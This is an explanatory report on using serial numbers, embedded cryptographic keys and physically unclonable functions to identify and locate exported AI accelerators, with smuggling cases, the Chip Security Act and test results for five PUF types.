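# Reliability and attack resistance of hardware fingerprints for tracking AI accelerators

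## Serial numbers, embedded keys and physical fingerprints

AI accelerators are processors designed for the large matrix calculations that machine-learning models use. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful accelerators, so officials and researchers want a reliable way to distinguish individual accelerators of the same model after they leave the factory.

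An inspector can identify a chip by reading a number such as its serial number, requesting proof of a secret (usually a cryptographic key inside the silicon), or measuring a physical trait. This physical trait, called a *hardware fingerprint*, is any measurable manufacturing difference that distinguishes a chip from others of the same design.

A serial number costs almost nothing, and anyone with a camera or a login to the machine can read it, but little ties the number to the chip. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe serial-number swapping, in which someone moves the identifier from one chip to another so that the wrong chip passes inspection. They suggest screening chips by serial number, then confirming their identity with a cryptographic check while they are powered on.

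That cryptographic check relies on an *embedded key*, a secret that the manufacturer places in the chip, usually in fuses that can be written only once. The inspector sends a fresh random number, a circuit in the chip signs it with the key without revealing the key, and the inspector checks the signature against public data that the manufacturer vouches for. A cheat can't reuse a recorded reply because the random number changes each time. If the signed reply also covers the chip's state, such as the firmware it is running, the process is called *attestation*. Nvidia fuses keys of this sort into the H100 at manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Anyone who extracts the key from a chip, or steals a copy from whoever generated it, can impersonate that chip.

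Manufacturers assign serial numbers and embedded keys, whereas a fingerprint is inherent to the chip, in the terms of *Physically Unclonable Functions* (Maes, 2012), a doctoral thesis at KU Leuven. Fingerprints remove the need to keep a list of used numbers or write anything into permanent memory. Another advantage is that even the manufacturer cannot choose a given chip's fingerprint. The disadvantages are that a fingerprint carries no meaning (it cannot encode a production date, for example) and never reads exactly the same twice.

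Maes also distinguishes identification, which is only a claim of identity, from authentication, which requires supporting evidence and some assurance that the party took part at the time. A serial number gives only identification, while a key gives authentication. A fingerprint can give either, depending on how the inspector obtains it. If a remote chip transmits its fingerprint as a string of bits, anyone who has seen the string can transmit it too, so the fingerprint gives only identification, as a serial number does.

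### How a memory cell produces a fingerprint

The best-studied hardware fingerprint is the *physically unclonable function* (PUF), a circuit that turns manufacturing differences into a repeatable digital output. The circuit can be purpose-built or already present in the chip. Its input is called the *challenge* and its output the *response*.

Electrical noise can change the response of a physical unclonable function (PUF) to the same challenge, so a PUF is not strictly a function. "Unclonable" means that nobody, including the chip's maker, can deliberately manufacture a second chip with the same random variations. Someone might still be able to write software that predicts the responses, or alter another chip after manufacture so that it gives the same ones.

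Engineers divide PUFs into weak and strong, a distinction that *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications*, by Herder, Yu and colleagues, treats as basic. A *weak PUF* has one or a few challenges, while a *strong PUF* has too many to record them all. With a strong PUF, a verifier can record a batch of challenges and responses in advance and use each pair only once, so an eavesdropper learns nothing reusable. A weak PUF reuses the same few responses, so they must stay secret inside the chip, where they are typically used to derive a cryptographic key. Maes also requires that a strong PUF have challenges whose responses remain unpredictable even to someone who has had the device for a long time. In 2012, he considered it an open problem whether any practical on-chip circuit could meet that standard.

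The most common weak PUF needs no special circuit because it uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast working memory found in most digital chips. An SRAM cell stores one bit with six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The output of each inverter feeds the input of the other, so the two hold each other in opposite states. The remaining two transistors connect the cell to the outside for reading and writing.

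With the power off, both sides of the cell sit at zero volts. When the supply voltage rises, the cell settles into one of its two stable states before anything has been written to it. If its two inverters were perfectly matched, the cell would come up as 0 or 1 at random because of noise, but real inverters always differ slightly. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026), in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, list among the causes random variation in the impurity atoms that set a transistor's behaviour, and roughness along the edges of its printed lines. Such defects shift the voltage at which each transistor switches on, making one inverter slightly stronger than the other, so the cell tends to settle the same way each time. The cell beside it, or the corresponding cell on the next chip, may settle the other way. In PUF terms, the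 cell's address is the challenge and its start-up value is the response.

*SRAM-Based PUF Reliability Prediction Using Cell-Imbalance Characterization in the State Space Diagram* (Torrens, Alheyasat and colleagues, 2022) measures how consistently memory cells start up. The experiment switched a memory of 16,384 cells off and on 1,000 times and recorded how often each cell came up as 1. About 92 percent of the cells had a clear preference for 0 or 1. The other 8 percent did not, and a few of those were close to coin flips. On average, a cell departed from its preferred value in 4.5 percent of start-ups. The cells without a clear preference appear to be spread fairly evenly between "almost always 0" and "almost always 1", so by a rough calculation they cause about half of these errors. The noise can also be used to generate random numbers. *Randomness in Integrated Circuits with Applications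 in Device Identification* (Holcomb, 2007) does this, and also takes an identifier from the mismatch between transistors in the same memory.

*Enrolment* is the first measurement of a chip's fingerprint, which the manufacturer or a registrar stores as a reference for later comparison. For SRAM, this means powering up the chip under controlled conditions and reading a block of memory before any software writes to it. Enrolment often includes finding unstable cells so that later readings can skip them, although Torrens and colleagues warn that the list of unstable cells may need revision as the chip ages.

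Reading the start-up pattern again requires restarting the device. Li and Merchant (2026), in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, surveyed 37 designs that use software alone to read a PUF from ordinary hardware, and they class the SRAM start-up designs as unavailable while the device is running. Maes points out that most commercial FPGAs (chips whose logic the user can rewire) clear their SRAM immediately after power-up, which rules out the method because the pattern is erased before anyone can read it.

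### Deciding whether two readings match

The *bit error rate* is the share of a chip's response bits that differ from enrolment when the chip is measured again. Ideally it is zero. The *between-chip distance* is the share of bits that differ between the responses of two chips.

The ideal between-chip distance is one half, because a reading of one chip is then no help in guessing the other. If two chips differed at every position, reading one would reveal the other completely. Any general bias towards 0 or 1 lowers the distance. If each bit is 1 with probability p, two chips differ at a given position with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50 percent when p is 0.5 and 42 percent when p is 0.7.

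A genuine chip almost never reproduces its enrolled response exactly, so the checker has to set a *threshold*, the maximum number of differing bits for two readings to count as a match. A *false rejection* occurs when the right chip's reading exceeds the threshold, and a *false acceptance* occurs when a different chip's reading falls within it. Raising the threshold makes false rejections rarer but false acceptances more common.

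If the bits are independent, both probabilities come from the binomial distribution, which is how Maes computes them. Write n for the number of bits, t for the threshold, e for the bit error rate and d for the between-chip distance:

False acceptance = the sum, for k from 0 to t, of C(n, k) · dᵏ · (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

False rejection = the sum, for k from t + 1 to n, of C(n, k) · eᵏ · (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k positions out of n.

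For example, with a response of 256 independent bits and a threshold of 64 differing bits, a genuine chip that errs on 5 percent of its bits shows about 13 wrong bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The threshold is more than fourteen standard deviations above that average. A different chip differs on half the bits, or 128 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. It would have to fall eight standard deviations below its average to pass, which has a probability of about 2.5 in 10¹⁶.

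The chance that two given chips match by accident is 2.5 in 10¹⁶. A registry of ten million chips contains about 5 × 10¹³ pairs, so the expected number of accidental matches is roughly 0.01, which means there is about a one in a hundred chance that any two chips in the registry are confusable. An inspector who compares one chip with the single record it is supposed to match runs only the 2.5 in 10¹⁶ risk. An inspector who searches all ten million records for an unlabelled chip runs a risk of about 2.5 in 10⁹.

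Moving the threshold shows the trade-off in numbers:

| Threshold (differing bits) | Right chip rejected | Random other chip accepted | Expected accidental matches among ten million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | about 8 in 10⁷ | about 6 in 10³⁷ | effectively none |
| 64 | about 1 in 10²⁷ | about 2.5 in 10¹⁶ | about 0.01 |
| 96 | effectively never | about 4 in 10⁵ | about 2 billion |

With a threshold of 32 bits, one round of checks on ten million genuine chips would wrongly reject about eight of them. With a threshold of 96 bits, the registry would be useless for searching. A threshold of 64 bits leaves genuine chips a wide margin, which they need because heat, voltage changes and age all raise the error rate. At that threshold, a chip with a 15 percent error rate would fail about one check in 100,000, and a chip with a 20 percent error rate would fail about one in fifty.

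The required length of a fingerprint therefore depends on the quality of the circuit. Maes calculated the lengths for several PUFs on one test chip, using pessimistic figures for each and requiring both kinds of mistake to stay below one in a million. SRAM, with an error rate of about 8 percent and a between-chip distance of about 49 percent, needed 89 bits and a threshold of 21, or 196 bits for one in a trillion. A PUF made from latches, another kind of storage circuit, had an error rate of about 26 percent and a between-chip distance of only about 31 percent, so it needed 9,344 bits to reach one in a million.

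All these figures assume that the bits are independent, but in real chips they are not quite independent. Neighbouring cells can influence one another, and a quirk of the layout can make the same position favour the same value on every chip. Maes estimated that, after allowing for such effects, each response bit carried at most 94 percent of the ideal unpredictability for SRAM, about 81 percent for flip-flops (another storage circuit) and about 72 percent for latches. He stresses that these are upper bounds, because nobody can be sure of having found every dependency.

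For SRAM, the loss of independent bits to correlation is tolerable. As a crude estimate, counting only 94 percent of the 256 bits raises the expected number of accidental matches among ten million chips from about 0.01 to about 0.1. Stronger correlation does far more harm. If, as an extreme case, the 256 bits came in identical pairs, only 128 would be independent. The chance that a random other chip passes would rise from 2.5 in 10¹⁶ to about 6 in 10⁹, and ten million chips would yield some 320,000 accidental matches. The average distance between chips would still be exactly half, so a reported average near 50 percent is weak evidence on its own that chips can be told apart. A registry would also need to see the spread of the distances, especially the smallest ones.

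The one-in-10¹⁶ figure also covers only accidental misidentification. It doesn't measure how hard it is to pass off one chip as another deliberately.

### Error correction and helper data

A threshold is enough when the checker holds the enrolled response and can count differences. But a cryptographic key derived from a PUF must have exactly the same bits every time, because one wrong bit makes it a different key. The chip therefore corrects its noisy response using *helper data*, which is stored and non-secret.

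As a simplified example, suppose a chip's enrolled response is 10110. At enrolment, the chip randomly picks one of two codewords, 00000 or 11111. Suppose it picks 11111. It compares the response and codeword position by position, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The result, 01001, is the helper data, which the chip can store anywhere. When the chip later powers up again, one bit has flipped and it reads 10010. Comparing this reading with the helper data in the same way gives 11011, which is not a valid codeword. The nearest codeword is 11111, and comparing that with the helper data recovers the original response, 10110.

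Error correction makes the response less secret. Anyone who reads the helper data 01001 knows that the response was either 01001 or 10110, so the five-bit response now holds only one bit of secret. Maes explains that, in general, a code that packs k bits of information into n bits can reduce secrecy by n − k bits. The toy code is also not reliable enough. With a 5 percent error rate, three or more of the five bits go wrong about once in 900 attempts, and a 128-bit key built from such groups would come out wrong about one time in seven. Practical designs use longer, more sophisticated codes, then compress the corrected response into a shorter key that is close to uniformly random. Designers must also protect the helper data from alteration, though they need not hide it.

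### Identity, ownership and location

If all of this works and an inspector's reading matches a record, the inspector has good grounds for thinking that this is the chip enrolled under that record. The fingerprint doesn't show who owns the chip or where it is, because the variations in its transistors don't change when it is sold or moved to another country.

A chip's ownership is recorded in legal documents. A *chip registry* is a database that links each chip's identity to an owner and an expected location, and it is reliable only if it is kept up to date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners and data-centre operators register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and every sale requires a new entry. If a buyer uses a shell company to hide its identity, the fingerprint will match and the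 entry will look correct even though the wrong party has the chip. Avellar and Grunewald treat identifying the real owner as a separate task that relies on customer checks and corporate records.

Locating a chip requires a separate measurement. In *ping-based location verification*, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The server must also confirm that the reply came from that chip and not from a closer device, and current proposals use an embedded key for this. The method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot locate a chip in a crate.

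Ansari also lists chip registries and location tracking as separate mechanisms with different weaknesses, and places physically unclonable functions under registries as a possible way to identify chips that still needs research on its security and feasibility.

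## What export-control enforcement needs from a chip's identity

An export licence lets a particular buyer receive accelerators in a particular country, but the accelerators usually change hands several times on the way. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described that route in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, and factories outside the United States make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

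The designer gives the chip its serial number and embedded key at the start of the supply chain. The server manufacturer then builds several chips into one machine, which has its own serial number. Distributors and resellers mostly handle whole machines and their paperwork, and they have little reason to switch on a server to check which chips are inside. The user is likely to be the first to do so, and in a smuggling case the user also has the most to hide.

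The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces the controls, looks for diverted chips in trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips and companies' own disclosures. Its officers also inspect some buyers' premises abroad. Sellers occasionally inspect buyers too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a press account of a Chinese company's $120 million order that triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff. US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but these trackers can't locate chips that have been removed from the shipment. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable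 way to know where chips went after the first export.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Researchers estimate smuggling by starting from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found, then guessing at the rest. The research group Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

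Epoch AI makes this estimate in two ways. The first adds up the alleged diversions, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for false or overstated allegations, and scales the result up for undetected cases. Two disputed cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, but the scaling affects the result even more. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators detect 25 percent of diversion, within a range of 10 to 80 percent. For every 100,000 known chips, the total would be 125,000 at 80 percent detection and a million at 10 percent. This method gives a median of about 530,000.

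The other method multiplies the number of grey-market vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. It gives about 700,000 chips, with a wider range because the number of vendors and the volume per vendor are both uncertain.

Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) presents an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate through 2025. Epoch AI compares them as follows, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

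| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The overlap between these ranges is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale route, so an error in the assumed number of vendors would affect all three estimates.

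Customs records are a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and not every server contains restricted chips. If the whole gap were smuggled accelerators, at the mix and prices Epoch AI assumes for the Super Micro case, it would equal roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Malaysia alone would then account for a bit over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

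### Serial numbers and labels in smuggling cases

The clearest public account of smugglers tampering with serial numbers is a press report, not a court finding. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of Super Micro servers already in China and attached the copies to other servers. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quoted the passage in his written testimony to a House committee, *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025).

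The copied numbers identified servers, not the chips inside them. An inspector who saw two servers with the same number would have known one was a copy, but the originals were in China, where American inspectors could not see them. Comparing labels with a list would not have revealed the copying.

In March 2026, US prosecutors described a different deception when they charged three people connected with Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, over the diversion of servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they used false documents and staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors. According to Epoch AI's reading of the indictment, the scheme sent $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary company, and prosecutors explicitly say that $510 million of them reached China.

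One of the three, an outside contractor named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiracy to evade export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the US government, and obstruction of justice (ServerNews, *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, 2026). Wally Liaw, Supermicro's co-founder, denies the charges against him (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Sun's admissions don't prove them.

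Other recent charges are also unproven. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people who allegedly helped forge documents to hide exports of AI servers, according to an Ars Technica report relayed by Slashdot (*Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026). In October the US Department of Justice announced a three-count indictment of the owner of a Californian technology company (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

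A better chip identity would help more against some of these schemes than others. If the dummy servers held no working accelerators, an inspector could have exposed them by switching them on and asking for a signed reply. The same test would expose a real server carrying another server's label, but it would not detect a forged end-user certificate for genuine chips.

The Megaspeed case is mostly of this last kind. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that suppliers shipped to it without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper, and that investigators still have to determine whether Nvidia knew it was a Chinese shell company. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving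 chips from other Nvidia customers.

Epoch AI also cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress have responded with a bill that would make exporters or buyers show where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members introduced a companion bill, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Senate version would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These could include export certificates, periodic location checks through a server,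 or software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes its central provisions. Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a mechanism for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, to the greatest extent practicable and with techniques feasible when the law takes effect. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits at the approved destination would also count.

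Rehman's main complaint is that "periodic" audits may be announced, so a buyer could rearrange its equipment beforehand. The 2024 report of copied serial numbers somewhat supports this complaint, because the smugglers acted after getting notice of an inspection.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, so Foster's account is the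 only public evidence of what they said.

Nvidia's later conduct fits Foster's account better than the association's. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting GPUs) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

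As of 5 December 2026 the Act was not law, but congressional leaders had agreed to put it and two other chip bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. McGuire expected Congress to pass the three measures by the end of the year.

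### How ping-based location verification works

The strictest option under the Act is ping-based location verification, in which a check runs in five steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its embedded key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public data on record for that chip.
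4. The server converts the elapsed time t into a maximum distance, c · t / 2, where c is the speed of light. It halves the time because the signal made the trip twice.
5. Other servers repeat the measurement, and the chip must lie within the maximum distance from each.

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a signed reply from a chip 5 milliseconds after querying it. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. It is therefore not in China, because the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least 12 or 13 milliseconds, or about 19 through optical fibre, where signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

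A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one next door on a congested network. Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer. Ping checks are therefore good at clearing chips that are where they should be. A slow reply, or no reply because a chip is switched off or disconnected, is a lead that someone has to follow up.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends locating chips by signal delay rather than satellite positioning because delay is harder to falsify, although it is much less precise. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in well under half a millisecond, so even a small additional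 delay inside the chip or the network spoils the estimate.

Twenty miles is more than enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell a data centre in Singapore from a warehouse just across the strait in Malaysia. That difference can matter. McGuire notes that a rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires licences for AI chip exports to both countries.

#### Why the server must know which chip answered

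The response time doesn't show which device replied. Suppose a buyer in Kuala Lumpur registers a chip, sells it to someone in Shenzhen and leaves another device running in its place. If the server doesn't check identity, the substitute's fast reply makes the registered chip appear to be in Kuala Lumpur still. The signature prevents this because only the holder of the registered chip's key can produce it. Forwarding the random number to the real chip in Shenzhen doesn't help either, since the round trip would delay the reply.

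This makes the location check only as good as the identity check. If someone copies the key into the stand-in, the server receives a correct signature from a nearby device and records the chip as present. The check is meant to catch the buyer, who has the chip in hand and may have months to work on it, so the identity has to withstand attack by the chip's owner. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* therefore proposes identifying the GPU by a hardware fingerprint.

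### Comparing location checks with inspections

In October 2026, CSET published a study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of methods for locating exported chips. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

CSET sorted the methods into five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation mechanisms. Geolocation covers satellite positioning, ping-based verification and *topology-based* methods, which infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

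To choose between physical inspections and ping-based verification, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. This result holds across the factors the researchers varied, but it could be wrong if an assumption shared by all the scenarios is wrong.

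Feldgoise told Tavenner that ping-based verification has serious limitations. It would raise the cost of smuggling, but nobody can know how much smuggling that would deter. CSET sees physical inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

Inspections have a strength that depends directly on identity. An inspector with a reliable list of chips can detect large-scale diversion by checking only a few of them. If a share f of the listed chips is missing, and the inspector picks n entries at random and asks to see those chips, the probability of finding at least one missing is:

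1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In the Megaspeed figures, about 37 percent of the imported GPUs were unaccounted for. If a site had a gap that large, a sample of ten entries from its inventory list would include a missing GPU 99 percent of the time. If only 1 percent were missing, an inspector would need to check about 300 entries for a 95 percent chance of finding one. The sample has to come from the list, because a sample from the racks would include only machines that are present.

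The calculation fails if the buyer can put any listed serial number on any machine. The buyer could then put ten randomly chosen numbers on ten available servers, and no chips would appear to be missing. Avellar and Grunewald's two-stage check, which screens chips by serial number and then confirms them with a cryptographic test, is a way to keep small samples informative.

### Who would keep the list

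Sampling and ping checks both require a chip registry, and the main proposals would give the records to different parties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that owners and data-centre operators report to a central regulator. IAPS also favours a centralised registry, combined with delay-based location checks. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is closer to a registry that the designer runs for its own products, which the US government could use for audits.

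Each arrangement leaves a gap. A regulator depends on sellers and owners to report each transfer honestly. A designer knows its own chips and direct customers, but the Megaspeed case suggests that its knowledge doesn't extend far beyond them. Even if Nvidia stopped selling to a company, its chips could still reach that company through other buyers. Requiring a registry entry for every resale would at least create a record that investigators could compare with shipments. McGuire also sees the Nvidia hearings as a warning against leaving export enforcement to private companies, and a registry run by the seller would have the same weakness.

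The type of identity matters most at enrolment. The designer is best placed to enrol a chip with an embedded key, since it already holds the public data needed to check the signature. Hardware fingerprint enrolment would have to happen at the factory or the server manufacturer, before the first sale that anyone has reason to distrust. A later measurement would only record whichever chip the seller chose to present.

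An inspector would then compare four things with the record. They can read the serial number from the label or from software, and use a signed reply or a fingerprint to check whether the chip is the one registered under that number. They can also compare the site with the registered location, but still have to check ownership in contracts and company records.

### Objections and replies

Some critics accept that a chip can be located but doubt that its location reveals much. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which might be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article argues that interpreting the location would take large infrastructure and international cooperation that don't exist. This is a strong objection to treating location as proof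 of compliance, but a weaker one to CSET's more modest aim of producing leads, since a chip that turns up in the wrong country is worth investigating regardless of who owns it.

Trade associations have also argued that the technology must first be "validated at a global deployment scale." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that this is circular, because companies can only validate a system at global scale by deploying it. The group points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop." Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which makes the general objection hard to sustain. But a large deployment among cooperative customers doesn't show whether such a system would hold up against owners who are trying to defeat it.

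The privacy concern is that location checks would tell a foreign company or government where a customer's machines are and when they are running. The Action Fund answers that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so location checks would add little. This is a good reply about engineering effort but a weaker one about privacy, since a customer may be content to collect such data for its own use and still object to an American regulator seeing it. But a ping check needs only a random number, a signature and an elapsed time, none of which reveals what the chip is computing.

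Foreign buyers may still see any such mechanism as a back door. CSIS asks whether embedded controls would preserve global trust in American technology. Beijing has already used the issue. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that Chinese officials summoned Nvidia representatives in late July 2025 over US location-tracking efforts and alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The bill's supporters answer that it mandates no particular technology and that buyers with offline systems could accept on-site audits instead. Nvidia has the most sales to lose from foreign distrust, but it has now chosen to impose tracking on many of its overseas customers. It did so three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced senators' questions about smuggling, so the decision may reflect political pressure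 more than confidence that customers will accept tracking.

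## Tests of temperature and voltage on 96 chips

A registry that enrols a chip's fingerprint at the factory has to recognise the chip later in another building, on another power supply and probably at another temperature. The fingerprint must also be hard to guess, or someone could supply it without having the chip. Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues tested five kinds of PUF for both properties in *PUFs* (2012). They put all five on the same custom chip, so the differences they found come from the circuits, not from different factories or laboratories.

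TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, produced the 96 chips on its 65 nm process. (Names like "65 nm" label manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean newer ones.) The university KU Leuven and the Dutch company Intrinsic ID designed the PUFs. Intrinsic ID sells PUF products, so it had a commercial interest in the results, and it supplied the raw readings at the hottest and coldest temperatures.

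### How the five circuits work

An *arbiter PUF* sends a signal down two paths at once and records which copy arrives first. The paths run through 64 switching stages, and each bit of the challenge sets one stage either to pass the signals straight through or to swap them. The paths are designed to be equally long, so manufacturing differences determine which copy arrives first. Each challenge gives one response bit, and 64 stages allow 2⁶⁴ challenges, which makes this a strong PUF.

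A *ring oscillator* is a loop of logic gates whose output flips back and forth at a speed that depends on its particular transistors. Each ring oscillator PUF on the chip had 256 loops with the same layout. The challenge selects one of the 32,640 possible pairs of loops, and the response bit records which loop is faster.

The other three types are SRAM, flip-flop and latch memories. Flip-flops and latches hold single bits inside a chip's logic and, like SRAM, power up with a characteristic pattern. The challenge is an address, and the response is the 32-bit word found there. Each chip had four SRAM PUFs of 8 kilobytes each, plus four flip-flop and four latch PUFs of 1 kilobyte each. The 96 chips together had about 25 million SRAM cells.

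### Error rates in heat, cold and noise

The researchers enrolled every PUF at 25 °C and 1.2 volts, the chip's normal supply. They then measured it again at −40, 25 and 85 °C, each at the normal voltage and at 10 percent above and below it. Manufacturers typically test consumer electronics to these limits. In a tenth condition, the researchers ran encryption continuously on a neighbouring circuit to imitate the electrical noise of a working processor.

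The researchers took 20 to 60 readings of each challenge under each condition, 340 in all. They used every possible challenge for four of the PUF types and 13,000 random challenges for the arbiter PUF.

At 25 °C, all five PUF types had error rates of at most 6 percent. At −40 °C, the error rate of the arbiter PUF hardly changed, those of the ring oscillator and SRAM PUFs rose slightly, and those of the flip-flop and latch PUFs rose so much that plotting them required a scale up to 30 percent. Heat of 85 °C had a similar effect. The arbiter, ring oscillator and SRAM PUFs stayed below 10 percent in every condition.

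If an inspector allows 64 wrong bits in 256, a 10 percent error rate is well within the limit, but at 28 percent most genuine chips would fail.

The noisy neighbour affected only the arbiter PUFs, mainly those closest to it. The paper's results section describes all five PUF types as robust to a 10 percent change in voltage, but its summary calls the arbiter PUF susceptible. The slides from the conference talk, also titled *PUFs* (2012), list the ring oscillator and latch PUFs as sensitive too. Both the paper and the slides report that voltage had little effect on SRAM PUFs.

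### How guessable the responses were

The researchers began with simple tests of unpredictability. They counted how often each PUF gave a 1 and ran its responses through a compression program, which can only shrink data that contains patterns. SRAM responses did not compress at all.

But a compression program can miss patterns, so the researchers also estimated how much uncertainty remains in one response when an attacker already knows related ones. For a memory cell, they assumed the attacker knew the values of the cells above, below, left and right of it. For an arbiter PUF, they assumed the attacker knew the responses to challenges that differed from the original by a single bit.

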